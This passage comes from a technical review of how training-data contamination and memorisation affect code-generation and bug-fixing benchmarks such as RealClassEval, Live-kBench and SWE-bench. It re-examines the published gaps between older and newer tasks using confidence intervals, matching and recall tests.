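Missing information about the project probably accounts for much of this difference. Almost half of the failures on the real classes were attribute errors, in which the code refers to something an object does not have. On ClassEval, only 2% of failures were attribute errors, and most were wrong results. Exposure may also have raised the ClassEval scores, because the benchmark dates from 2023, before the cutoff of every model in the study with a stated cutoff.

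The missing information makes RealClassEval a potentially sensitive test of memorisation. A model that had memorised a class could supply names it could not otherwise infer. If this happened often, scores should be higher on the older classes.

| Model | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 4.6 | −4.3 to 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.1 | −9.5 to 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | −4.2 | −12.3 to 3.6 |
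| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.6 | −12.9 to 3.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | −6.1 | −14.4 to 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | −6.3 | −14.0 to 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS | −9.1 | −17.5 to −0.5 |

Six of the seven models did better on the newer classes. Only GPT-OSS's gap is statistically significant, with or without the paper's correction for multiple comparisons, and it is the opposite of what contamination would produce. The average gap is −3.8 points. With a correlation of 0.5 between models, its margin of error is about ±6 points, which is compatible with no difference.

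The direction of the result also depends on how the tests are counted. Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis with all the tests pooled, which gives more weight to classes with many tests. Four of the seven gaps then favour the older code, and the average gap becomes 0.4 points. None of the pooled gaps is significant, even though the pooled analysis treats tests of the same class as independent, which overstates its precision. The study therefore does not show that models are generally better at newer classes.

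The first version of the paper concluded that "memorization does not explain real-world failures". The 2026 revision reports no evidence that familiarity with related code helps much, and calls the result suggestive. This more cautious reading is better, partly because CodeSearchNet consists of separate functions, so a model trained on it would not necessarily have seen the complete classes.

Codestral is the exception in both analyses. Its gap of 4.6 points is 9.8 points above the other six models' average gap. All seven attempted the same classes, so any drift that affected them equally cancels out of this comparison. With a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even after allowing for the fact that Codestral was chosen as the most extreme model.

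Codestral may have benefited more than the others from exposure to the older code. But it was also released the earliest of the seven, in May 2024, so it may have been trained on less code that uses the libraries in the newer classes. For example, some of the tests involve MCPContext, and MCP usually stands for Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. This kind of drift affects some models more than others, so it does not cancel out when the models are compared.

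### Whether the older and newer classes are comparable

The newer classes average 188 lines of code and 3.7 methods, compared with 74 lines and 2.5 methods for the older ones. Rahman and colleagues report no significant difference on these measures. But with 200 classes in each half, the means are more than five standard errors apart, and chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a million samples.

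The filters also kept a much smaller share of the newer repositories (1,735 of 91,048, or about 2%) than of the older ones (2,970 of 13,590, or about 22%). The licence requirement alone removed two-thirds of the newer repositories that had reached that stage and a quarter of the older ones. The newer repositories that passed may therefore be much less typical of new projects than the older ones are of established projects.

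Wrong results made up a larger share of the models' failures on the newer classes (18%) than on the older ones (5%). Rahman and colleagues suggest that recent projects may test their code more explicitly. That cannot be the direct cause, because Pynguin generated the tests for both groups. The difference more likely comes from the classes or from how Pynguin handles them.

Better documentation is unlikely to explain the higher scores on newer classes. When the researchers removed all documentation, the average pass rate fell by only 0.9 points on the newer half and 2.1 points on the older half. Even if the newer classes were much better documented, this could explain only a small part of a gap like GPT-OSS's.

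AI-written code is a more plausible explanation here than in Cao and colleagues' study, because the newer classes date from 2025. If AI wrote 29% of them, which is the US estimate for early 2025, an advantage of 13 points on those classes would produce the average gap of −3.8. The true share could be higher or lower, because Daniotti and colleagues found more AI use among people new to GitHub (41% of their code, compared with 28% for the most experienced users) but less outside the US.

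In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues added the complete code of the two most similar older classes to the prompt for each newer class. With full documentation, the average pass rate rose by 1.6 points, and no model's improvement was significant. With partial documentation, it rose by 4.3 points. Similar code should usually help more in the prompt than in the training data. Exposure to related classes alone would therefore probably produce only a small gap between older and newer classes, although a memorised copy of the class itself could help far more.

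### Matching and adjustment

The difference in size could hide a real effect of exposure. In the following invented example, exposure raises the pass rate by 10 points on every kind of older class, and models have a higher pass rate on large classes than on small ones.

| | Older half | Newer half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classes | 150 classes, 30% pass rate | 50 classes, 20% pass rate | 10 points |
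| Large classes | 50 classes, 50% pass rate | 150 classes, 40% pass rate | 10 points |
| All classes | 200 classes, 35% pass rate | 200 classes, 35% pass rate | 0 points |

The overall gap is zero because the newer half contains more of the larger classes, which are easier. If large classes were harder, the imbalance would exaggerate the gap. In that case, a fair comparison on RealClassEval would favour the newer code even more than the published comparison does.

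Rahman and colleagues' results do not settle which of these applies. They fitted a regression that relates the pass rate to several features of the code the models generated. Each extra line lowered the outcome by 0.002, which they describe as a small effect. But 114 extra lines, the average difference between the original classes, would lower it by 0.23. That is roughly 10 points, or about a fifth of the difference between synthetic and real classes. In the same regression, each additional decision point raised the outcome by 0.043, so five or six more would cancel the effect of the extra lines.

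**Matching** deals with such imbalances by comparing similar items. For each newer class, a researcher finds an older one with about the same number of lines and methods, and discards any class without a match. In the invented example, this leaves 50 pairs of small classes and 50 pairs of large ones, and the gap between the newer and older classes in these pairs is the correct 10 points.

Matching older classes to newer ones shrinks the sample. RealClassEval's gaps have standard errors of about 4.3 points, so the smallest detectable gap is about 12 points with 200 classes per half. With 100 pairs it would be about 17, unless the matching removed some of the noise. Researchers can avoid this loss by matching before they test the models. Rahman and colleagues had 2,970 older repositories, so they could probably have found an older match for most of the 200 newer classes.

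**Covariate adjustment** keeps all the data and uses a regression to estimate the gap between items with the same measured features. A simple version is

pass rate = a + g × older + c₁ × ln(lines) + c₂ × methods,

where "older" is 1 for the older half and 0 for the newer half, and g is the adjusted gap. This works well if the equation describes the effect of size correctly and both halves contain classes of every size. If there are hardly any large older classes, the regression has to guess how models would have done on them. Matching makes this problem visible, because many newer classes would have no partner.

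Rahman and colleagues wanted to explain the low scores on real code, so their regression compares each half with the synthetic classes. When the regression also accounts for test coverage, the older half is 0.902 below the synthetic classes and the newer half is 0.950 below. Subtracting these gives a rough adjusted gap of 0.05 in favor of the older half, or about 3 points if the difference between synthetic and real code is 50 to 60 points. The published gaps average −3.8 points, so adjustment may reverse the direction of the result. But this estimate covers only the classes with coverage data, and Rahman and colleagues did not test whether it differs from zero.

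Adjusting for features of the generated code is also a problem, because exposure can affect them. A model that remembers a long class may write a long answer, so adjusting for length could remove part of the effect of memory. Perplexity has the same drawback, since it tends to be lower on text that a model has seen. The size of the original class is safer to adjust for because it was fixed before any model attempted the task.

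Cao and colleagues could have applied the same popularity rule to their older and newer functions, and Rahman and colleagues could have matched classes on size, but neither method can correct for unmeasured differences. For example, the newer code might still use less familiar libraries or contain more AI-written passages.

Comparing models can remove some of this unmeasured drift, as it did for contest problems, but RealClassEval has no suitable comparison model. Its older half dates from 2019 or earlier, so all seven models could have seen it. Adding classes written between July and September 2024 would help, because those months fall between the stated cutoffs of GPT-4.1 (June 2024) and GPT-5 (October 2024).

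## Bug fixes made before and after the cutoff

To fix a bug in a large project, a model must first find the faulty code, a step that contest problems and single-function tasks don't require. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the usual form of the task. The model receives a bug report or feature request from GitHub, along with the project's code from just before the developer's fix. It then writes a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. The patch succeeds if it makes the same failing tests pass as the developer's fix did, and the tests that already passed still pass. Current studies usually use an agent, a model that can search files, run commands and revise its patch over many steps.

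A fix has a clear date, but most of the code around it predates the cutoff, whether the fix came before or after. The training data may therefore cover the project equally well in both cases, which differ mainly in whether the data could include the fix. Even a memorised fix helps only if the agent edits the right place. *BenchChecker* examined 30 bugs that ten leading agents all failed to fix, although the fixes were probably in the models' training data. In 16 of them, the agents failed mainly because they looked in the wrong part of the code.

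### Linux kernel crashes

For their benchmark, Live-kBench, Huang and colleagues collected 534 bugs that crash the Linux kernel. For each bug, the agent gets a crash report, a program that triggers the crash and more than 20 million lines of source code. It can compile its patched kernel and run the program again. The final patch counts as resolving the crash if the crash does not return in 25 runs.

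Under a second, stricter measure, a patch is "equivalent" if it resolves the crash and has the same structure and logic as the developer's fix, ignoring variable names. A language model makes this judgement.

Huang and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro ten times on every bug. The table compares the 218 bugs fixed by the end of January 2025, the model's published cutoff, with the 316 fixed later. The 95% intervals are simple ones calculated from counts inferred from the percentages.

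| Outcome for Gemini 3 Pro | Older | Newer | Gap in points (95% interval) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash resolved, first attempt | 78.4% | 72.2% | 6.3 (−1.1 to 13.7) | 9% |
| Equivalent patch, first attempt | 15.6% | 13.0% | 2.6 (−3.5 to 8.7) | 20% |
| Crash resolved within ten attempts | 92.2% | 88.9% | 3.3 (−1.7 to 8.2) | 4% |
| Equivalent patch within ten attempts | 33.0% | 26.3% | 6.8 (−1.1 to 14.7) | 26% |

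Results are better on the older bugs in all four rows, but every interval for the gap includes zero. The agreement between the rows adds little evidence, because they cover the same bugs and some of the same attempts. Huang and colleagues call Gemini's advantage significant, but they give no intervals. For equivalent patches at the first attempt, the smallest detectable gap is about 9 percentage points, which is large compared with a pass rate of 13%.

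Averaging over all ten attempts removes some noise. The averages are 77.8% and 72.9% for resolved crashes, a gap of 5.0 points, and 16.7% and 13.6% for equivalent patches, a gap of 3.1. Calculating exact margins of error requires the results for each bug, but the published figures are enough to estimate their range. Two-thirds of the older bugs never received an equivalent patch, so success varies widely between bugs, and the margin of error on the equivalent-patch gap is at least about ±4.0 points. That gap is therefore not significant. For resolved crashes, the margin could be anywhere from ±4.1 to ±7.4 points, so the 5.0-point gap may or may not be significant.

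Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a similar pattern. Averaged over three attempts, with a spending limit of $5.60 per bug, it resolved 67.9% of the older crashes and 61.8% of the newer ones. Its patches were equivalent for 13.3% of the older crashes and 11.3% of the newer ones. The 2.0-point gap in equivalence is too small to be significant. Whether the 6.0-point gap in crashes resolved is significant again depends on the unpublished results for each bug.

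Sonnet 4.5 may have trained on the "newer" fixes from February to July 2025, while Gemini could not have seen them if its published cutoff is right. If exposure matters, Sonnet should do better relative to Gemini on those roughly 170 bugs than on the 146 or so from August to December. The benchmark's public dashboard can filter results by fix date, so testing this would not require new runs.

### What "25%" means

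The Live-kBench abstract reports an "up to 25% higher equivalent patch rate" on bugs fixed before the cutoff. This is the relative difference in the last row of the table, where 33.0% is about 1.26 times 26.3%. The absolute gap is 6.8 percentage points. The relative difference is the largest of eight that the paper reports, and a 95% interval for it runs from 3% lower to 64% higher.

A gap of a given number of percentage points is larger in relative terms when the starting rate is low. At the first attempt, Gemini's gap in equivalent patches is less than half its gap in resolved crashes in percentage points, but more than twice as large in relative terms. Relative differences also depend on whether successes or failures are counted. Within ten attempts, Gemini's success rate was 3.3 points higher on the older crashes, which amounts to a 4% higher success rate or a 30% lower failure rate.

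A ratio is a reasonable summary if exposure during training multiplies the model's chance of success. But without the two underlying rates, readers can't tell how many extra bugs the model fixed or compare the result with studies that report differences in percentage points.

### Matching the developer's fix

Many different patches can stop a crash, including some that leave the underlying error in place. Huang and colleagues found patches that return early to skip the faulty code, or that replace an invalid value without dealing with the error that produced it. An agent can find such a patch by trial and error, but it is much less likely to arrive at the developer's own fix by accident. Having seen that fix should therefore increase equivalence more than crash resolution.

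One of their experiments supports this. Letting Gemini test its patches during the task raised its crash resolution rate from 58.1% to 75.0%, averaged over three attempts, but its equivalent patch rate rose only from 15.0% to 15.3%. Writing an equivalent patch seems to depend on something that crash feedback doesn't supply, possibly memory of the fix or a proper understanding of the bug.

Some bugs also have one obvious fix. If a report says that an empty name should raise an error, most programmers would write nearly the same two lines. *BenchChecker* found hints about the solution in the reports for about a third of the successfully fixed bugs it examined. Low similarity can also mislead, because an agent that remembers the idea behind a fix may write it differently, especially after many rounds of editing.

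The older kernel bugs could therefore have produced more equivalent patches simply because their fixes were easier to guess. Fix size doesn't support this explanation, since 42% of the older fixes changed at most five lines, compared with 47% of the newer ones. The two halves are less well matched by subsystem, as 47 of the newer bugs come from subsystems that are absent from the older half. In the extreme case where Gemini produced no equivalent patches for those 47 at the first attempt, its rate on the remaining newer bugs would be 15.2%, almost the same as the 15.6% for the older half.

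Among first-attempt patches that stopped the crash, 19.9% were equivalent in the older half and 18.0% in the newer half. Almost half of the 2.6-point gap in equivalence therefore comes from Gemini resolving more of the older crashes, for whatever reason. Among bugs that it resolved at least once in ten attempts, 35.8% had an equivalent patch in the older half and 29.5% in the newer half. That 6.3-point difference looks more like memorisation, but its margin of error is about ±8.5 points.

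The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, also introduces some error. It assesses each patch nine times, and the majority verdict counts. On 79 patches that people had already assessed, it agreed with them on 71, missing 5 of the 25 equivalent patches and wrongly accepting 3 of the other 54. If those error rates apply equally to both halves, they shrink the gap by about a quarter, so the measured average gap of 3.1 points would correspond to a true gap of about 4.2. The margin of error would grow in the same proportion, so the statistical significance would not change.

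But those 79 patches all concern bugs fixed before the cutoff, so nobody has checked the judge on newer bugs. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, has the same January 2025 cutoff as Gemini 3 Pro. If it recognises older fixes, it may judge them differently. Kernel developers could test this by assessing a sample of patches for bugs fixed before and after the cutoff, without knowing the dates.

### SWE-bench before and after 2023

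Comparisons of bug fixes by date go back to the original SWE-bench paper, in which Jimenez and colleagues compared results on tasks from before and after the start of 2023. The benchmark's 2,294 tasks come from 12 popular Python projects. To make the tasks easier, the researchers gave each model the files that the developer had edited.

| Model | Before 2023 | After 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 4.87% | 4.23% |
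| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.49% | 0.77% |
| GPT-4 (a quarter of the tasks) | 1.96% | 0.0% |
| SWE-Llama 7B | 2.95% | 3.46% |
| SWE-Llama 13B | 3.98% | 3.85% |

Jimenez and colleagues concluded that difficulty "does not correlate with issue resolution date." They found this promising because it suggested that models were not simply reproducing later versions of the code.

The data are too limited to support a strong conclusion. The percentages imply that Claude 2 solved 99 of 2,034 older tasks and 11 of 260 newer ones. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between these rates, calculated with a method suited to low rates, is about −2.7 to 2.8 percentage points. Exposure could therefore account for more than half of Claude 2's successes on the older tasks without producing a significant gap. GPT-4's fall to zero is equally weak evidence of contamination. It attempted only about 65 of the newer tasks,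 and a model with a constant 1.96% success rate would fail all of them 28% of the time. The split is also not based on the models' cutoffs. GPT-4 and ChatGPT-3.5 had a September 2021 cutoff, so the older tasks include more than a year of fixes that these models had not seen.

*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) still cites this comparison as a reason to think that contamination has a limited effect on SWE-bench results. Its experiments use Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among other models, in agents that solve up to 70% of the tasks. A null result for models that solved fewer than 5% is very weak evidence about agents like these.

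### Splitting SWE-bench by what survived

Most SWE-bench fixes date from before 2023, so nearly all of them are older than recent models' cutoffs, and a date split no longer works for those models. *BenchChecker* instead splits tasks by whether the fix was still in the project's code at the cutoff. Developers of code models tend to collect recent copies of repositories, so a fix that was still there is more likely to be in the training data. If someone had removed or rewritten the fix by then, *BenchChecker* treats the task as clean.

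The paper applies this split to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench whose tasks people had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. Removing the probably contaminated tasks lowered GPT-4's score from 22.4% to 12.9%, a relative drop of 42.5%. The best system in the comparison, built on the 2025 model Doubao-Seed, dropped by only 5.2%. The paper interprets the trend towards smaller drops as a sign that newer models generalise better.

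Much of that trend comes from using relative figures. The next table uses the published counts to compare tasks whose fix was still in the code with tasks whose fix was not. The last column gives the average of the same comparison made within each of the benchmark's four difficulty levels.

| Model | Relative fall reported | Fix still in code | Fix not in code | Gap | Gap at equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
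| GPT-4 | 42.5% | 25.8% | 12.9% | 12.9 points | 9.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 52.0% | 33.3% | 18.7 points | 15.0 points |
| Claude 4 | 8.7% | 80.4% | 70.1% | 10.3 points | 5.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 10.3% | 74.9% | 64.4% | 10.5 points | 6.1 points |

Measured in points, GPT-4o has a larger gap than GPT-4, and the gaps for Claude 4 and GPT-5 are only slightly smaller than GPT-4's. Difficulty explains part of these gaps. For Claude 4, tasks that take a developer one to four hours make up 14% of the clean group and 5% of the other group, and adjusting for difficulty halves its gap. The adjusted gaps have margins of error of roughly ±7 to ±10 points, so they are significant for GPT-4 and GPT-4o but not for Claude 4 or GPT-5.

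So the gaps may have shrunk between 2024 and 2025, but by far less than a fall from 42.5% to 5.2% suggests. Even the adjusted gaps could reflect something other than memory, since code that developers later rewrite may be harder to fix for reasons that a rough estimate of working time doesn't capture. Asking models to recall SWE-bench fixes can test memory more directly.

### Old benchmark against new benchmark

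Several groups have instead compared SWE-bench Verified with a separate, newer set of tasks. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, automatically collected 1,319 tasks from issues created in 93 Python projects between January 2024 and April 2025. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the same settings on both sets solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of the new tasks.

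The 24-point difference is too large to be due to chance, but the two sets differ in more than date. People screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while a program selected the new ones. The new fixes are also larger, changing 3.3 files on average compared with 1.7 in the full SWE-bench. The agent did much worse on larger fixes. It solved 48% of the new tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix changed three or more files.

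The choice of projects seems to matter less. Zhang and colleagues report that the agent solved 23.0% of the 216 new tasks from SWE-bench's own projects, compared with 18.9% of the other new tasks. They suggest that agents may be overfitted to the familiar projects, but this 4-point difference has a margin of error of about ±6 points. The agent's results on old and new tasks from largely the same projects still differ by 20 points, which could be due to the date, the screening or the size of the fixes.

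Results within the new set favour the last two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so its training data could have included many of the fixes from early 2024 but hardly any from 2025. Yet its score stayed fairly stable from quarter to quarter, dipping slightly at the end of 2024 and recovering in early 2025. It should have fallen if exposure caused most of the 24-point difference. However, SWE-bench's tasks have been copied and discussed far more widely than these, so exposure could still have a larger effect there.

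Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, built a benchmark that continually adds tasks from GitHub and runs every model in the same simple agent, five times per task. They also ran seven open models on SWE-bench Verified, and all seven did worse on the new tasks. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, for example, solved 39.7% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks but 21.3% of the new ones. They suggest contamination as a possible cause, but acknowledge that automatic collection can let through tasks that are badly described or impossible to solve.

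Comparing models with each other partly avoids this problem, because they all face the same flawed tasks. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 beat the December version by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but trailed it by 0.6 points on the newer tasks. Extra exposure to SWE-bench could explain this, but so could training that suits SWE-bench's style or, with only 105 newer tasks, chance.

SWE-rebench allows a cleaner comparison, between tasks from January 2025 and tasks from March and April. The published percentages imply 117 tasks in the earlier set and 105 in the later one. Nine of the thirteen model configurations scored higher on the later tasks, and the average score rose from 12.5% to 13.0%. Only GPT-4.1 declined noticeably, from 31.1% to 26.7%.

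GPT-4.1's 4.4-point decline is within the margin of error, which is at least ±9 points once the choice of tasks is included. The standard errors that Badertdinov and colleagues give for its two scores, 0.8 and 1.1 points, are too small to judge the decline by, because they measure only how much the score varied between five runs on the same tasks. Exposure to the tasks in training is also an unlikely cause, because GPT-4.1's stated cutoff is June 2024, before both windows.

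A better design would keep the source, selection rules and agent the same and change only the date. SWE-bench-Live, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, is now large enough for this. Huang and colleagues report that by January 2026 it had 1,087 tasks from before the end of Gemini 3 Pro's cutoff month and 801 from after it. At a 50% pass rate, the smallest detectable gap would be about 6.5 percentage points, roughly half the smallest gap detectable with the kernel bugs.

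### Refreshed benchmarks in 2026

Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, are another source of bugs with known dates. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 229 bugs in LLVM, a widely used compiler system, and split the bugs at each model's release date. They also asked LLVM developers to review every patch that passed the tests. The developers could accept a correct fix that differed from the original, which a test of equivalence would reject.

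With the researchers' own agent, GPT-5 passed the tests for 49.3% of the bugs fixed before its release and 85.7% (12 of 14) of those fixed afterwards. The developers accepted only 4 of those 12 patches, so the valid-fix rate on the newer bugs was 28.6%, compared with 19.5% on the older ones. That difference could easily be due to chance. With a general-purpose agent, GPT-5's pass rate was about 21% on both older and newer bugs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested on 21 newer bugs, and its pass rate on them was also no lower than on the older ones.

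Zheng and colleagues conclude that contamination has no substantial effect, and suggest that the newer bugs may include few difficult ones. But 5 of the 14 bugs fixed after GPT-5's cutoff (36%) are of medium or hard difficulty, compared with 24% of those fixed before it.

A more serious problem is that the study separates older from newer bugs by GPT-5's release date, August 2025, rather than its stated training cutoff, October 2024. The collection begins in late August 2024, so most of the "older" bugs date from after the cutoff. The study therefore largely compares unseen bugs with other unseen bugs, and it would show little or no gap even if exposure had a large effect.

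Newer releases of SWE-rebench contain fixes made after some current models' training cutoffs. *VERSE* (2026), a paper on improving the software around coding agents, uses the July 2026 release as a test set, which covers 15 May to 1 July and has 111 tasks in Go, Java, Python, Rust and TypeScript. Four of the Java tasks fail with their reference solutions in the researchers' setup, which leaves 107. All 107 postdate GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff of April 2026, but most date from before the end of June, the cutoff month for the latest Claude models.

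Older tasks are more plentiful. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) alone has 32,079 tasks linked to issues, in 20 languages. But with 107 newer tasks and a 50% pass rate, the smallest detectable gap could not fall below about 13.5 points, however many older tasks were added. Pooling several releases would lower that limit. At the pace of the July release, collecting 392 newer tasks would take about five and a half months. Comparing them with 392 older tasks in the same mix of languages could detect a gap of 10 points.

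## Controlled exposure and tests of recall

A comparison by date assumes that a model's training data included much of the older code and little of the newer. Researchers can avoid this assumption by adding test items to the training data themselves, searching training data that developers have published, or checking whether a model can reproduce details that aren't in the prompt. Experiments with added items measure b, the benefit of exposure in the gap identity. Searches and recall tests give a better idea of s_old, the share of the older half that was in the training data.

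### Planting test items in the training data

A test question and its answer can both appear in a model's training data without appearing together, or only one of them may appear. *Rethinking the effects of data contamination in Code Intelligence* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four cases. If the task is to write Java code from an English description, the training data may contain only the description (input-only exposure), only the code (output-only), both in separate documents (unpaired), or both in the same document (paired).

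The researchers trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, from scratch on Java or Python functions, with and without the test items in the training data. Each model went through its training data 20 times. They then fine-tuned it on one of three tasks: translating code between languages, generating code from a description, or summarising code in English. They scored the answers with BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches the wording of a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and METEOR, a similar measure. Neither measures whether the code works.

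After fine-tuning, none of the four kinds of exposure made a significant difference to either model. For GPT-2, the fine-tuning had hidden an effect. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 scored 7.2 for generating Python after paired exposure and 4.0 without exposure. For translating Python to Java, the scores were 29.4 and 20.0. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on just 500 examples, the advantage generally lasted for about five passes through the examples and then faded.

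This doesn't show that post-training erases current models' memory of test problems. The full fine-tuning used up to 100,000 examples of the same task, repeated 50 times each, for a total of up to 5 million presentations. Earlier exposure to the test items totaled at most 20,000 presentations (1,000 items, 20 times each). Post-training for a general-purpose model is spread over many more tasks and may include copies of test problems.

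LLaMA 33B and StarCoder, two larger models, were too expensive to retrain. Yang and colleagues instead took 100 samples per task from the models' published training data and compared results on these with results on copies in which they had renamed the variables and functions. Paired exposure raised the BLEU score in every comparison, by 13.4% on average. The absolute increases were small. StarCoder scored 35.3 on the original Java samples and 32.8 on the renamed ones, and 9.3 on the original Python samples and 7.9 on the renamed ones. The other three kinds of exposure had no significant effect.

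The renamed copies may be harder simply because the new names fit less well. The researchers renamed the output-only samples in the same way, so those results give a rough idea of the size of this effect. StarCoder scored 1.3 points lower on the renamed Java and 0.2 points lower on the renamed Python, but neither difference is significant. Poorly fitting names might therefore explain up to half of the 2.4-point difference for paired Java, but little of the 1.3-point difference for paired Python.

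The p-values also account only for variation between runs on the same 100 samples. The researchers ran each model five times on the original samples and five times on the renamed copies, then compared the scores. Every significant result for the larger models has a p-value of 0.012, the lowest that this form of the test can produce with five runs per group, which means that all five scores on the originals were higher than all five on the copies. Random variation between runs is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference, but the test doesn't show that another 100 samples would give the same result.

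Yang and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that researchers need not keep building new benchmarks based on cutoff dates for tasks whose inputs and outputs usually sit in separate files, such as writing tests or translating code. For the larger models, they tested unpaired exposure only on translation, with two models from 2023 and a score based on wording.

The distinction still helps in interpreting comparisons by date. People often post a contest solution together with the problem, which is paired exposure. A bug report and its fix are usually separate, with the report in the project's issue tracker and the fix in its code. Exposure should therefore produce larger gaps on contest problems than on bug fixes. The gaps reported so far fit this pattern, although the models and years differ.

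### Searching for copies of test problems

When a developer publishes its training data, researchers can search it directly for the test problems. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched for the reference solutions to MBPP and HumanEval in the GitHub part of the Pile and in Python code from The Stack. They first compared each solution, character by character, with every stretch of code of the same length. They then ran the 500 closest matches for each problem through a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of programs and ignores variable names. They counted a problem as seen if either method found a perfect match.

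The Stack contained a match for 20.8% of the MBPP problems and 18.9% of the HumanEval problems, although its builders had already tried to remove both benchmarks by text matching. The Pile had matches for 3.6% and 12.2%. Models did far better on the problems with matches in their own training data:

| Model and benchmark | Match found | No match found |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 15.5B on MBPP | 71.2% of 104 problems | 33.8% of 396 |
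| StarCoderBase 15.5B on HumanEval | 64.5% of 31 | 22.6% of 133 |
| CodeGen-NL 16B on HumanEval | 60.0% of 20 | 8.3% of 144 |

Problems that have matches may be easier, because a short, standard program is both easier to write and more likely to have a match in a large collection of code. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that counts the positive numbers in a list, and the search found a perfect structural match in a function that counts values of zero or less. A model doesn't need to have seen that function to solve the exercise, because such loops are common.

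Riddell and colleagues could check whether the 104 MBPP problems that StarCoderBase had seen were easier than the rest, because they also had results for CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile. The Pile had matches for only 2 of the 104. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of the 104 and, by calculation from its overall score, about 22% of the other 396. The 104 problems were therefore not easier for a model that had not seen their solutions, and may have been harder. This is like comparing two models with different cutoffs, except that the researchers know what each model trained on. The result makes exposure by far the best explanation for StarCoderBase's 37-point advantage.

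The same check doesn't work for HumanEval because 16 of the 20 problems with matches in the Pile also had matches in The Stack, so both models had seen largely the same problems. CodeGen-NL's large advantage on these problems could come from exposure, from the problems being easier, or from both.

StarCoderBase failed an exercise that asks for the closest smaller number than n, even though its training data contained at least ten programs similar to the reference solution, which returns n − 1. Code that only subtracts one doesn't show which problem it solves, so the failure fits Yang and colleagues' finding that output-only exposure has little effect. The 37-point advantage on the other matches suggests that many of them came with a description of the problem, but Riddell and colleagues searched only for the solutions.

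The search also shows that a large benefit from exposure can produce only a modest gap in overall scores. StarCoderBase scored 41.6% on all of MBPP and 33.8% on the problems without matches, so exposure raised its overall score by about 8 points, even though it roughly doubled the pass rate on the problems the model had seen. Researchers comparing MBPP with new exercises of equal difficulty would have needed about 600 problems in each set to detect that gap.

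### Naming the file and recalling the fix

Researchers can test what a model recalls even when its training data is secret. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang and colleagues gave models a bug report without the project's code and asked which file contained the bug. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) reports that the models were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on other projects.

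The second figure suggests that models can often work out the file from the report. The 23-point difference is only a rough measure of memory for the benchmark, because SWE-bench's twelve projects are very well known. A model that has learned how Django is organised could name the right file for a bug reported after its training cutoff. Repeating the test on new bugs from the same twelve projects would separate knowledge of a project from memory of a particular fix.

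Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested for more specific knowledge. Experts divided each SWE-bench Verified report into pieces and revealed them to the model one round at a time, from general to specific. After each round, they checked whether the model had produced details of the task not yet in the prompt. They found clear evidence of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks for every model. In more than 18%, the model recalled part of the fix or details of the tests.

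The 65% probably includes some good guesses, since a model may be able to infer the name of a file or function from the first few pieces, but the 18% is harder to explain by guessing. Chen and colleagues did not report the same test on tasks from after the models' cutoffs, so we don't know how often the experts would have seen "leakage" in a task the model had never encountered.

Song looked for recall by having Claude Opus 4.6 solve nine SWE-bench Verified tasks five times each in separate sessions. For two Django bugs, all five patches were identical, very close to the official fix, and produced in about five seconds each. An obvious one-line fix could also produce identical patches, but the patches for both bugs applied cleanly to the project's code even though the model had seen only the bug report. A patch normally includes some of the surrounding lines, which are hard to guess.

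For a third task, the model wrote almost the same patch every time, but the patch was wrong. Consistent output can therefore come from memory of something other than the official fix, or from a repeated mistake. Song reports that the method separates contaminated tasks from others perfectly (p ≈ 0.012), but Song classified tasks as contaminated partly by the same behaviour that the score measures. A fair test would need tasks whose exposure is known independently.

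Researchers can also compare successful patches with the official ones. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE Atlas* for tasks that involve reorganising existing code. They divided the number of added lines that the two patches share by the number of distinct added lines across both. The average similarity was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4, which they consider inconsistent with copying from memory. But patches with these averages could still include exact copies. If a fifth of the patches were identical to the official ones and the rest had a similarity of 0.39, the average would still be 0.51. It is also unclear how similar the patches would be if the model had seen none of the solutions. Live-kBench provides that kind of baseline by comparing patch equivalence before and after the cutoff.

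### Disguising the project

If agents rely on memory of a project, changing its appearance should lower their scores. Chen and colleagues changed SWE-bench Verified tasks in four ways without changing what the code does. They reworded the bug report, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code around the bug.

| Model and tasks | Original | Disguised | Fall |
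|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points |
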